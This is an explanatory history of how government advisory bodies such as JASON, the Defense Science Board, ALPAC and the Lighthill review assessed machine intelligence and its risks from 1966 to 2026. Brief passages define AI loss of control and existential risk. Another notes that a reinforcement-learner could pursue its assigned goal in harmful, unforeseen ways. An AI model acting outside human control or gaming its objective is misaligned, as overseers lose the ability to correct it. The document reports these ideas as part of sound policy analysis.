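# How government science advisory bodies have assessed the risks of advanced AI, 1966 to 2026

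## What a science advisory body is and how it produces advice

A science advisory body is a group that a government asks for findings and recommendations on a technical matter. The government does not have to follow its advice. Most members come from universities, companies and laboratories, though some bodies mix outsiders with officials and a few consist only of officials. Governments have asked such groups about machine intelligence since the 1960s. At first they mostly wanted to know whether it would work and what it could be used for, and questions about whether it was dangerous came later.

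A study's sponsor is the office that commissions it, pays for it and receives the result. The sponsor, or a legislature with authority over it, sets the remit, which is the question the group must answer and the limits it must stay within. The remit may be written into a statute, a charter or a tasking letter. The work usually follows the same steps. Someone chooses the members, who hear briefings and read documents. Some of them write a draft, and reviewers and security officers go over it. The sponsor then publishes all or part of the report, or withholds it.

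### From the question to the release

A nuclear weapons study that ended in March 2026 shows these stages clearly. JASON, a group of academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, examined how plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, change with age. Liang (2026) reported in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that Congress commissioned the work in an appropriations act for fiscal year 2024. The report went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the weapons.

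JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) relied for its evidence on the NNSA's own laboratories, a military requirements document and the reports of another NNSA advisory committee. Outsiders who judge a secret programme mostly have to learn about it from the people who run it. A panel on an open subject can instead use evidence synthesis, which means collecting and weighing published research rather than producing new findings.

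The panel concluded that the plutonium was ageing slowly and that the changes seen so far gave no reason to doubt the weapons' current performance. It also urged the NNSA to develop the capacity to make new pits, in case problems appeared later.

Reviewers check a draft for accuracy, and a clearance process determines who may read it. For example, the executive summary of JASON's report on nuclear weapon cores had the word "unclassified" in its title, but a marking on the same page restricted it to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its contractors. In July 2026 the NNSA released the two-page summary with all of its text blacked out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* that JASON's two earlier analyses of the subject had come with public summaries. The code on the blacked-out pages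 refers to an exemption for the government's internal deliberations in the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which anyone may request federal records. On 7 August the NNSA released the summary with its text restored, but it continued to withhold the full report.

Nuclear secrecy does not explain all such cases. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Department of Agriculture had also invoked the exemption for deliberations when it refused to release an unclassified JASON study of ways to evaluate crop production.

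### Four American bodies

Four US bodies matter most in the American record on AI, and each stands in a different relation to the government it advises.

About 20 atomic physicists formed JASON themselves in January 1960 to advise on nuclear matters, and only the group's own leadership has invited new members since (Finkbeiner, 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*). Members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to work on questions from five to ten agencies. This is the best-known example of a summer study, in which a panel hears briefings and then drafts its report in a few weeks of intensive work. JASON has no government charter and works under a contract managed by the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company.

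The Defense Science Board (DSB) belonged to the Pentagon, which appointed its members and assigned its tasks. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) exists by presidential order, and each president since 1990 has re-established it. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) by statute, for a limited term and a single subject.

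| | JASON | DSB | PCAST | NSCAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | January 1960 | 1956; merged into a new board in 2026 | 1990 | August 2018; closed in October 2021 |
| Legal basis | None of its own; a government contract | Authority of the Secretary of Defense, under the Federal Advisory Committee Act | Presidential order, under the same act | Defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019 |
| Who pays | The agencies that ask the questions | Department of Defense, about $3.7 million a year in 2022 | Department of Energy | Department of Defense budget |
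| Who sits | Scientists with top-secret clearances, chosen by JASON | Up to 40 experts, chosen by the department | Up to 24 members in 2026, chosen by the president | 15 commissioners: 12 chosen by leaders of congressional committees, three by the secretaries of defense and commerce |
| What is published | Some unclassified reports; half to three-quarters of studies were classified in 2011 | Many task force reports; others stay classified | Reports and letters to the president | Interim reports and a final report of March 2021 |

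Estimates of JASON's size differ. Finkbeiner put it at 30 to 40 scientists, while a Pentagon contract notice of May 2026, reproduced on the tender site HigherGov as *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, put it at about 70. The lower figure may leave out senior advisers, who stay on after they stop participating fully. JASON paid its members $850 a day in 2004. Under the Defense Science Board's *DSB Charter* of May 2022, DSB members received only travel and subsistence costs. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) notes that PCAST's members are volunteers. The DSB stopped being a separate body when the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced the DSB's merger with the Defense Innovation Board.

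### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Most American advisory committees work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, or FACA. Congress passed it out of concern that committees had multiplied and were operating inconsistently and without transparency, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service overview (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). Agencies reported 1,021 committees under the act in fiscal year 2023, 58 per cent of them required by statute.

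The current U.S. Code chapter, *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), applies to any group that the president or an agency establishes or "utilizes" to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Such a committee may not meet without a filed charter stating its purpose, the official it reports to and its expected cost. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and neither the appointing authority nor any special interest may improperly influence its advice. A federal official must attend every meeting and may adjourn it; for most committees that official also approves the agenda. The public may attend meetings, for which the implementing rules require 15 days' notice, and may inspect minutes, drafts and working papers, subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The committee expires after two years unless it is renewed or a statute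 provides otherwise. Officials keep the power to decide. After a presidential committee submits a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about it or why he proposes to do nothing.

The exceptions are wide, and they matter a good deal for studies of military AI:

- Committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve sets up or uses fall outside the act. So do those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, if the director finds that national security rules out compliance.
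- Committees of the National Academy of Sciences follow separate rules. An agency may not use their advice if it managed or controlled the committee.
- An agency head may close all or part of a meeting, for reasons that include secrecy, by giving the grounds in writing.
- Subcommittees that report to a parent committee, and gatherings held only to collect information or draft papers, escape the rules on open meetings.
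- Congress can exempt a committee by statute.

Whether FACA applies can also depend on the word "utilizes". Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that, under the implementing rules, an agency utilizes a group only when it exercises "actual management or control" over it. JASON probably falls outside FACA on this ground because it picks its own members and works through a contractor, though their overview does not discuss JASON by name. A lawsuit was needed to settle whether FACA applied to the NSCAI.

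A body can also comply with FACA while meeting in private. The DSB's charter required it to deliberate on every task force's advice at a properly announced meeting, open to the public unless the law allowed it to be closed. Defense One (2026) reported that in practice the board met in private, while the Defense Innovation Board, which answered to the same department, held public meetings.

### What can shape a conclusion

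Two books have shaped how scholars think about science advice. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied the committees that advise American regulators. She argued that advisers and officials negotiate where science stops and policy starts, and that the advice carries authority only if others accept that boundary. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. sorted advisers by role. A "science arbiter" answers a decision-maker's factual question, an "issue advocate" argues for one course of action, and an "honest broker" lays out the range of options. Pielke was particularly worried about advisers who argue for a policy while appearing only to report the science.

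Neither book is about AI, but both suggest examining the conditions under which people wrote a report as well as its text. Those conditions include membership, secrecy, the sponsor's interest and the remit.

Membership matters because experts arrive with views. In 1967 four JASON members wrote a secret study of the likely consequences if the United States used tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. One of them, the physicist Steven Weinberg, later admitted that they had largely expected their conclusions from the start, and that he would not have taken part otherwise. Experts may also have a conflict of interest, a financial or career stake in what the panel concludes. FACA's safeguards against such conflicts depend on a member's legal status. "Special government employees" must disclose their finances and avoid conflicts. "Representatives" speak for an industry or another group, and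 agencies do not review them for conflicts. The DSB's charter ruled out representatives unless a statute required them. But the under secretary who sponsored the board's studies also reviewed the list of candidates for membership, in consultation with the department's White House liaison.

JASON chooses its own members, and defenders such as the Federation of American Scientists have argued that this prevents anyone from skewing its studies by appointing political allies. But self-selection has also kept the membership narrow. In 2011, only a tenth of the members were women, and half were still physicists.

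Secrecy can make scientific advice better or worse. Classified science comes from small, isolated communities and cannot go through ordinary peer review, so errors may survive longer. JASON's members consider themselves especially useful for correcting these errors. Meeting in private may also make it easier to tell a sponsor that a favourite project will fail, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. In 2006 the Federation of American Scientists noted that JASON did not publicize its membership and held its meetings behind closed doors.

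Readers may suspect that a sponsor's interests shaped the advice, but this is hard to prove. The NNSA had a large programme to make new plutonium pits and often cited ageing as a reason for it. JASON still found that plutonium ages slowly, which was awkward for the agency, but the agency controlled the finding's release. Sponsors can also end the relationship. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, told JASON to admit three people of DARPA's choosing and cut off its money when the group refused. A higher Pentagon office rescued JASON. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the contract, and the NNSA gave JASON a temporary one. However, officials told Finkbeiner that they do not go to JASON unless they really want the answer.

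The remit may affect the advice more than any of these. In 2006 a full JASON study put the minimum lifetime of most of the weapon components that contain pits at more than 100 years. In 2019 the group wrote a two-page assessment of the state of ageing research, which called for the country to re-establish pit production "expeditiously", and the NNSA used it to help justify its plans. The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, because one estimates a lifetime and the other recommends insurance against being wrong, but someone who read only the first would get a very different impression from someone who read only the second. Some remits also exclude whole subjects. JASON gives no policy advice and thinks it cannot usefully do social science, which leaves out much of what one would want to know about how people and institutions would use a powerful AI system.

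### The terms of the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad, human-like cognitive ability rather than skill at one task. There is no agreed test for AGI, and reports define it differently, so two panels that disagree about when it will arrive may mean different things by it. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable existing general-purpose models at a given time.

"Autonomy" has two senses. In military and engineering writing, it usually means that a machine can act by complex rules without an operator. A missile defence battery that fires at whatever matches a stored profile is autonomous in this sense. Elsewhere, it means that a machine can set its own goals. A panel may reasonably conclude that the battery is manageable with good testing and clear rules of engagement, but that conclusion is almost irrelevant to a machine that sets its own goals.

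Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. The definition does not require AGI or human-like motives. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Loss of control is one proposed route to such an outcome, but many imaginable losses of control would be far less severe. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe while people remained fully in charge, for instance by helping someone build a weapon.

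### Will it work, will rivals get it first, could it do great harm?

Reports on AI often merge these three questions, although they call for different evidence.

Whether a technology will work is an engineering question, which physics can sometimes nearly settle. JASON once studied a railgun for the army, a weapon that uses electric current to drive projectiles along metal rails. The panel agreed that it could outshoot ordinary artillery, but found that shrinking it to fit a tank would require too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme. Advisers assessing AI have had fewer established physical principles to rely on. They have no equation for predicting what the next learning system will be able to do, so they have to extrapolate from the systems they have seen.

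Whether rivals will develop a technology first depends on their budgets, talent, equipment and intentions, and much of the evidence about these is secret or guesswork. Being first is also always relative, so a country can lead in a technology that never becomes important.

A panel judging whether a technology could cause great harm has to assume that it works, fully or partly, and then ask who would control it, how it could fail and what would stop the damage. Accidents and tests provide some evidence. But there can be no past cases of human extinction, so panels have to rely on argument, analogy and the study of lesser failures.

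Readers can mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. "AGI is decades away" is a claim about feasibility, but readers easily take it as reassurance about danger, even though less general systems may do serious harm well before then. "Our rivals are ahead" is a good reason to hurry if the main danger is a rival having the system, but a faster race could make matters worse if the system is dangerous no matter who builds it.

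The 1967 study shows that whether a weapon works is a separate question from whether it suits a particular purpose. Nobody doubted that tactical nuclear weapons would explode, but the study found that they would be of little use against scattered forces. It also considered what would happen if the other side obtained and used such weapons too, and concluded that in the worst case American fighting capability in Vietnam "would be essentially annihilated".

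## Early expert reviews of whether machine intelligence would work, 1966 to 1985

Governments first asked outside experts to assess machine intelligence after funding it for some years, to decide whether to continue. The American review of 1966 and the British review of 1973 therefore mostly examined whether the research was producing anything worth the money. In the early 1980s the Pentagon asked its advisers how it could use the technology. The 1985 dispute over missile defence was an early case of advisers disagreeing in public about whether a decision could safely be left to a machine.

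### ALPAC and machine translation

Translation was one of the first uses proposed for the digital computer, and during the Cold War American agencies particularly wanted English versions of Soviet scientific papers. By the mid-1960s the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and closely related subjects. In October 1963 the foundation's director, acting for all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included linguists and computer scientists, two of whom, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation.

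ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) starts with why a government might pay for research on machine translation. The research could be intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's work, or it could promise early savings or meet a practical need. The committee judged that the sponsors had mostly wanted practical results, so it studied translation as a whole and found no shortage of translators. One federal service, the Joint Publications Research Service, had about 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The federal government spent about $13 million a year on translation. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanize such a small and already depressed trade.

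The 1966 report "Language and Machines" defined machine translation as a computer turning machine-readable text into useful text in another language without any human translating or editing. By that definition, nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine. The Air Force ran a large Russian-to-English system, but human posteditors corrected its output.

John Carroll, a committee member from Harvard, compared the quality of six English translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian each rated 144 sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A rating of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The students also compared each sentence with a careful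 translation of the original to judge how much meaning the sentence had lost, and these ratings put the six translations in almost the same order. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones.

ALPAC estimated translation costs for a hypothetical agency whose analysts needed 11 million Russian words translated a year. In those estimates, postedited machine translation cost more than one kind of human translation and less than another. Hutchins (2014), a historian of the field, nevertheless summarized ALPAC as concluding that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation.

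| Method | Quality, as ALPAC judged it | Cost for 11 million Russian words |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine translation with posteditors | Fair | $400,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Raw machine output | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |

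The committee counted readers' lost time as part of the cost of raw output. Raw output cost $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, $13.97 less than the Joint Publications service at $21.60. But it took twice as long to read, which added 80 cents for each analyst's time, so the saving vanished once 18 people read the same text. One agency routinely made 175 copies of a translation, and with 175 readers the government would lose about $126 per 1,000 words. That figure assumes that somebody reads every copy, which seems doubtful, and the committee itself worried elsewhere about translations that nobody read.

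ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It did not rule out a sudden success, but thought one very unlikely. It was also wary of demonstrations. In January 1954, a computer translated some simple, selected sentences for Georgetown University and IBM. Ten years later, four newer systems translated an ordinary article on space biology, one of them turning guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and the results read worse than the 1954 sentences.

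The committee had good evidence about the systems of its day, and a sponsor could reasonably use it to decide whether to buy one. The evidence was a much weaker basis for a forecast, because Carroll's students could rate only the output of methods that already existed. Programs that learn from large collections of translated text eventually made machine translation useful.

ALPAC still wanted the government to fund computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) as a science, and to pay for practical aids to human translators. The academy's reviewers feared that sponsors who read the report in isolation would cut off linguistics too, so Pierce wrote a separate statement asking for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five research centres. The academy printed part of that statement at the front of the report.

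Support for machine translation itself collapsed. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Hutchins (2001) wrote in *Machine translation over fifty years* that the ALPAC report virtually ended American research on the subject for more than a decade. But Hutchins also noted that sponsors were already increasingly concerned about the lack of progress by 1964, so ALPAC may partly have justified a cut that was coming anyway.

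### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, faced a similar decision a few years later. It was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the Edinburgh group was pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most researchers in the United States used. The council's head, Brian Flowers, requested an outside view, according to the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Instead of a committee, Flowers chose James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who was well known for his work on fluids and had no background in AI. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, finished in July 1972, and called the result a "highly personal view". The council published it as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), together with four replies.

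Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its purpose:

- Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, recognizing speech or assembling products.
- Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, covered models meant to explain how brains and minds work.
- Category B lay in between, and its letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities, for example by playing chess or stacking blocks, without doing a useful job. Their main justification was what they might contribute to automation and brain research.

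Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and in brain research. Programs did well when researchers had built in extensive human knowledge of one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings. He found the results discouraging when researchers had aimed at general ability. After some 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like a good amateur at an English county club, and he credited even that mostly to the people who had worked out how the programs should score a position. Since the work meant to bridge automation and brain research was not holding the field together, he expected AI to split up over the next 25 years and its parts to join neighbouring subjects.

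Lighthill blamed many of the failures on what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by searching has to consider sequences of choices, and each added step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of choices at that step. Suppose a program has ten choices at each step and can check a million sequences a second. A five-step problem has 100,000 sequences, which take a tenth of a second to check. A ten-step problem takes almost three hours, and a fifteen-step problem takes about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time. This is why Lighthill doubted that methods which worked with a few blocks on a table top would work in a larger world.

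Programs can get round the problem with a heuristic, a rule of thumb for which choices to ignore. If a heuristic cuts the ten choices to two, the fifteen-step problem has only 32,768 sequences, and the same computer can get through them in about a thirtieth of a second. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who wrote one of the replies, gave the everyday example of going first to London to travel from Cambridge to Edinburgh. Such a rule is usually sensible but not always right. Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked, but he objected that people had to supply them, so the intelligence was really human. He reported a general view, which he evidently shared, that nobody should expect the twentieth century to produce a highly general system that could learn its way around a large body of knowledge.

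The arithmetic is correct, but it rules out only blind search. It leaves open whether a program could find good heuristics for itself. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, made this point in his reply. He wrote that researchers had known about the explosion for years, and that nobody could yet say how far good heuristics would take them. Sutherland wanted the B to stand for "basic" research into the principles of intelligence, which he argued had produced most of the ideas and programming languages used by the rest of the field. But he thought much of the work in British laboratories was about seven years behind that of the leading American groups.

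Needham mostly sided with Lighthill. He denied that AI researchers had invented many of the programming techniques they took credit for, and he thought the term "artificial intelligence" covered activities too varied for anyone to have a sensible policy for or against it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh accepted the criticism of the technology but thought Lighthill had undervalued programs as precise, testable theories of how people think. He suggested calling this work "cognitive science".

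The sharpest complaints about evidence came from Donald Michie, who had founded the longest-established British research group, at Edinburgh, and had a good deal to lose. Lighthill had listed leading American researchers among those who helped him, but according to Michie, he had read their work without asking for their opinions. Michie also suggested that Lighthill should have asked to see the experimental robots when he visited Edinburgh. He compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that the science of aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft design with the study of bird flight, and that robots were likewise only equipment for testing a general theory of intelligence, which was still at a primitive stage.

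The timing of a single review can also affect its verdict. Less than two years before Lighthill wrote, Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had produced a program that could hold a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table. The program restored some researchers' optimism, and Lighthill added a postscript to explain why it had not changed his mind. He admired the work but pointed out that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about a very small world. Sutherland saw the same program as a successful result of ten years of basic research, with newer and more flexible programming languages already on the way. Both described it accurately but disagreed about what would come next, and Lighthill could not settle that with two months of reading.

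In June 1973 the BBC staged a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, and Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued against him.

The introduction to a later reprint of Lighthill's report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council, lasting almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major effort did not begin until a meeting in September 1982. The meeting's findings fed into the Alvey programme, a large British computing initiative. As in the American case, the reaction went further than the advice. Lighthill had made no costed recommendations, and he had expected substantial progress in both automation and brain research.

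### The Defense Science Board and Strategic Computing

The Pentagon's advisers were much more hopeful by the early 1980s. In 1981 the DSB held a summer study on the technologies that would matter most to American forces in the 1990s. George Heilmeier, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, chaired the panel. The *1981 Summer Study Panel on Technology Base* (1981) listed 17 technologies that could improve military capability roughly tenfold. Machine intelligence was one of them, along with stealth and supercomputers, and the panel asked for more money for it. The panel also drew up questions for planners to ask about any project, including what was new about the approach, what difference success would make to the user, and how long the work would take. None was about the harm the technology might do if it succeeded.

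DARPA soon started a large programme, set out in *Strategic Computing* (1983), to create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for the military. Roland's history of the programme, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002), covers it up to 1993.

In January 1983, before DARPA published its plan, Under Secretary of Defense Richard DeLauer asked the Defense Science Board for a list of high-priority military uses. In his memorandum, he told the new task force to assume that compact, powerful supercomputers would be available by the 1990s, so the panel did not have to consider whether the hardware would be available. DARPA had requested the study, its director sponsored the task force, and one of its programme managers served as executive secretary. According to the minutes of the fifth meeting, the panel was to take DARPA's programme into account, but its recommendations should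 stand on their own merit.

The chairman was Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had helped to create DENDRAL, the program that Lighthill had singled out for praise. DENDRAL was an early expert system, a program that applies facts and rules collected from human specialists. In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), the panel put expert systems at the core of its proposals. It recommended seven areas for further work:

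- autonomous vehicles
- battle management
- an automated assistant for pilots
- electronic warfare
- ballistic missile defence
- war simulation
- logistics

DARPA had chosen three test problems to drive its research: a self-steering land vehicle, the pilot's assistant, and planning for battles at sea and in the air. The panel called this approach "absolutely right".

The panel was much more guarded about what the programme would deliver, and warned the board not to expect "smart weapons" or even prototypes that troops could use. Nobody knew exactly how to give a vehicle good enough vision, or how to make a computer follow a pilot's ordinary speech. Researchers could handle what the panel called "primitive toy problems" in these areas, but moving from those to real problems would be hard.

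The panel said a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and a database of 10,000 items, and take a day to produce an answer. A system on which lives depended would need 10,000 rules, 10 million items and an answer within a second. Until recently, expert systems had cost about $1,000 per rule to build, so the rules alone for one such system would have cost around $10 million. Faster computers would help, but the panel expected the slowest parts of the job to be developing the techniques and then getting very large programs to work.

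This was close to Lighthill's finding that programs succeed by using a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject. He had taken that as a reason to doubt AI as a unified field, but Lederberg's panel, which was considering a list of narrow military tasks, treated the need for so much knowledge as a burden to plan for.

The members disagreed on how soon any of this would happen, and some worried that inflated hopes would distort what the Pentagon bought over the next decade. Lederberg printed their views as signed appendices rather than try to force a consensus. Some of the appendices contradicted each other, and he warned readers that no member could agree with all of them.

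### The dispute over missile defence software

These reviews mentioned danger only in passing. Some of Lighthill's correspondents expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000, but he cited this only as an example of a wild prediction. Longuet-Higgins ended his reply with the fear that automation which ignored the study of human thought would "inflict multiple injuries on human society", but he did not say what those injuries would be. Lederberg's panel came closer to discussing danger. It observed that many programs were already too complex for any one person to understand, and it considered anxiety about this well founded. It hoped that expert systems could help people write and check such software.

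Missile defence turned that worry into an open dispute. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its computers would have to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and fire them, all within minutes, leaving people little or no time to check the computers' decisions. In 1985 the office in charge of the initiative set up a panel on computing for battle management. David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada who had worked for years on software for US Navy aircraft, joined the panel but resigned in June. He explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

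Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. Engineers can trust a bridge after a limited number of tests because a small change in the load usually has a small effect, so they can infer how the bridge will behave under loads between the ones they tested. In software, however, one wrong character can change everything a program does, and a large program can be in far too many states for anyone to test them all. In practice, people come to rely on large programs after long use has exposed the worst mistakes.

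Missile defence software could not go through that process. Its designers would not know in advance what weapons and decoys an attacker would use. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions, and the first real battle would be over before programmers could correct any errors. The system might work, but the government would have no sound basis for relying on it.

He did not think AI would solve the problem. He found the rule-based programs then in fashion especially hard to trust, because programmers arrived at the rules by studying people and by trial and error. Such a program might do well on familiar cases and then fail on a new one, such as a nuclear attack.

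The other panel members continued as the Eastport Study Group, chaired by Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California. Late in 1985 they reported that the software was feasible. They accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that a tightly centralized system would need unmanageably complex software. They proposed planning the whole defence around what programmers could manage. Battle stations would act largely on their own, with loose coordination, so that engineers could build and test simpler programs and one failure would not bring down the rest.

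Parnas replied that the stations would not really be independent, because they would still need each other's data to track targets and pick out decoys. Stations running the same software could also all make the same mistake at once.

Much of the disagreement was about what the software had to achieve. The Eastport group asked whether engineers could build a useful but imperfect system, and a defence that stopped many of the warheads might meet that standard. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. A country that gave up its own missiles and relied on the defence would need to know before the first attack that it worked. The United States never built the full system, so neither view was tested.

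## JASON's 2017 study of AI and artificial general intelligence

Thirty years after the missile defence dispute, the Pentagon again asked scientists how far it could rely on a new kind of software, this time AI. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) addressed that question, as well as warnings from some well-known people that AI might one day end humanity. The panel thought those warnings were misplaced, but it doubted that anyone could properly check the AI systems the Pentagon wanted to use.

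### A summer of briefings

JASON carried out 20 to 30 studies a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated*. Each study has its own task order under the MITRE contract, as Lobner explained in a post last updated in 2020. The sponsor briefs the members, who then question outside experts, argue among themselves and write the report. JASON can study classified questions, but its 2017 AI study covered only unclassified basic research, and nobody briefed the members on weapons under development.

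The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sponsored the study. Seventeen people briefed JASON over three days in June and July 2016: nine from universities, seven from government and one, Peter Norvig, from Google. Having only one briefer from industry is a little odd, since the panel concluded that cutting-edge AI research increasingly required the data and computers of large organizations. The report, published in January 2017, lists the briefers but no authors. *Signatures of Aging* (Drell, Jeanloz and colleagues, 1998), a JASON study of nuclear weapons, lists its authors on the title page.

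### How JASON explained deep learning

Much of the report explains deep learning to technical readers who have no background in computer science. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a non-linear function. A common choice leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the non-linear function, multiple layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

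Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are right. For a unit with one input x, one weight w, no constant, an output a and a correct answer y, one measure of the error is ½(y − a)². If w × x is positive, the computer adds (y − a) × x, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, to the weight.

Suppose the input is 2, the weight is 0.5 and the correct answer is 3. The output is 1, which is 2 too low, and the error, measured as half the square of that difference, is also 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 (the difference) × 2 (the input) = 0.4, to 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the error has dropped to 0.72. In a network with many layers, back-propagation works backwards from the error at the output to find the right change for every weight.

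Researchers had all of this by the 1980s, but JASON explained that they lacked large sets of labelled examples and hardware fast enough to train on them. In 2012 a seven-layer network trained on graphics processors won ImageNet, an image-classification competition, and the 2015 winner had 152 layers. Google's error rate in recognizing single spoken words fell from 23 to 8 per cent in two years. Accuracy improved when researchers enlarged the network, the training data and the computing power together, but hardware limited how far they could scale up. A typical network of the time was small enough to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors.

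The panel was impressed by deep learning but did not think it would take over the whole field. It used the word "dogma" for the belief that a network should learn everything from data and that nobody needs to know why an answer works. It expected neural networks to end up as parts of hybrid systems. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, already combined neural networks with a search through possible moves.

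### AI, AGI and two kinds of autonomy

JASON defined AI largely by who worked on it, namely computer scientists in fields such as vision, robotics and language. It described AGI as a small research area within AI, aimed at building machines that could do any task a person might do. It placed this area within knowledge representation and reasoning, the study of how a machine can store facts and draw conclusions from them. The panel therefore used "AGI" sometimes for a group of researchers and sometimes for the ability they hoped to produce, without noting the shift.

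JASON was more careful to distinguish between two senses of "autonomy", which can mean following complex rules or setting one's own goals. Its examples of machines that merely follow rules included a navy aircraft that could land on a carrier without a pilot and a South Korean sentry robot that could demand a password and shoot anyone who got it wrong. The panel considered such machines "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals, and worried that the Pentagon's phrase "autonomous weapons" would confuse the public.

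The distinction is useful, but it leaves out a kind of machine that appears later in the report. In reinforcement learning, programmers give a computer a score to maximize, and it learns by trial and error which actions raise the score. Google DeepMind had used this method on 43 old Atari video games, and its program beat people at about half of them. The program had no will of its own, because the programmers chose its goal, but they did not write its strategy for playing the games. A more powerful machine of this kind could do harm by pursuing its assigned goal in a way nobody foresaw.

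### The argument about existential threat

The panel came to the subject through an open letter of January 2015, whose signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Hawking had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". JASON answered that to most computer scientists the claimed threats seemed "at best uninformed", and went on to defend that view. Its argument rests on four claims:

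- Most computer scientists do not take the threat seriously.
- The predictions of disaster concern AGI, and not the kinds of AI that are advancing quickly.
- AGI is a small research area with no sign of a revolution.
- Deep learning advances in one domain at a time and may affect AGI only modestly.

JASON relied on a panel of prominent AI researchers convened by Stanford University, rather than a survey of computer scientists. The panel had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". JASON was probably right about majority opinion. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Serious AI Challenges that Require Our Attention* (2017) described it the same way, though it also relied on the Stanford panel. But the panel looked ahead only to 2030, and Hawking had given no date, so someone could consistently agree with both.

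People within the field were also worried. In its question to JASON, the sponsor attributed the open letter to "many leading AI researchers" as well as other scientists. JASON also cited Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer. Dario Amodei, who helped lead that project, had since co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017). His paper is weak evidence of such worry, because people can work on safety without fearing extinction.

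The evidence from 2023 is stronger. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, along with more than 350 others. It would be hard to call either man uninformed, since Hinton had co-written the 1986 paper that JASON credited for back-propagation and Hassabis ran the company that built AlphaGo. The signatures do not show what most computer scientists believed.

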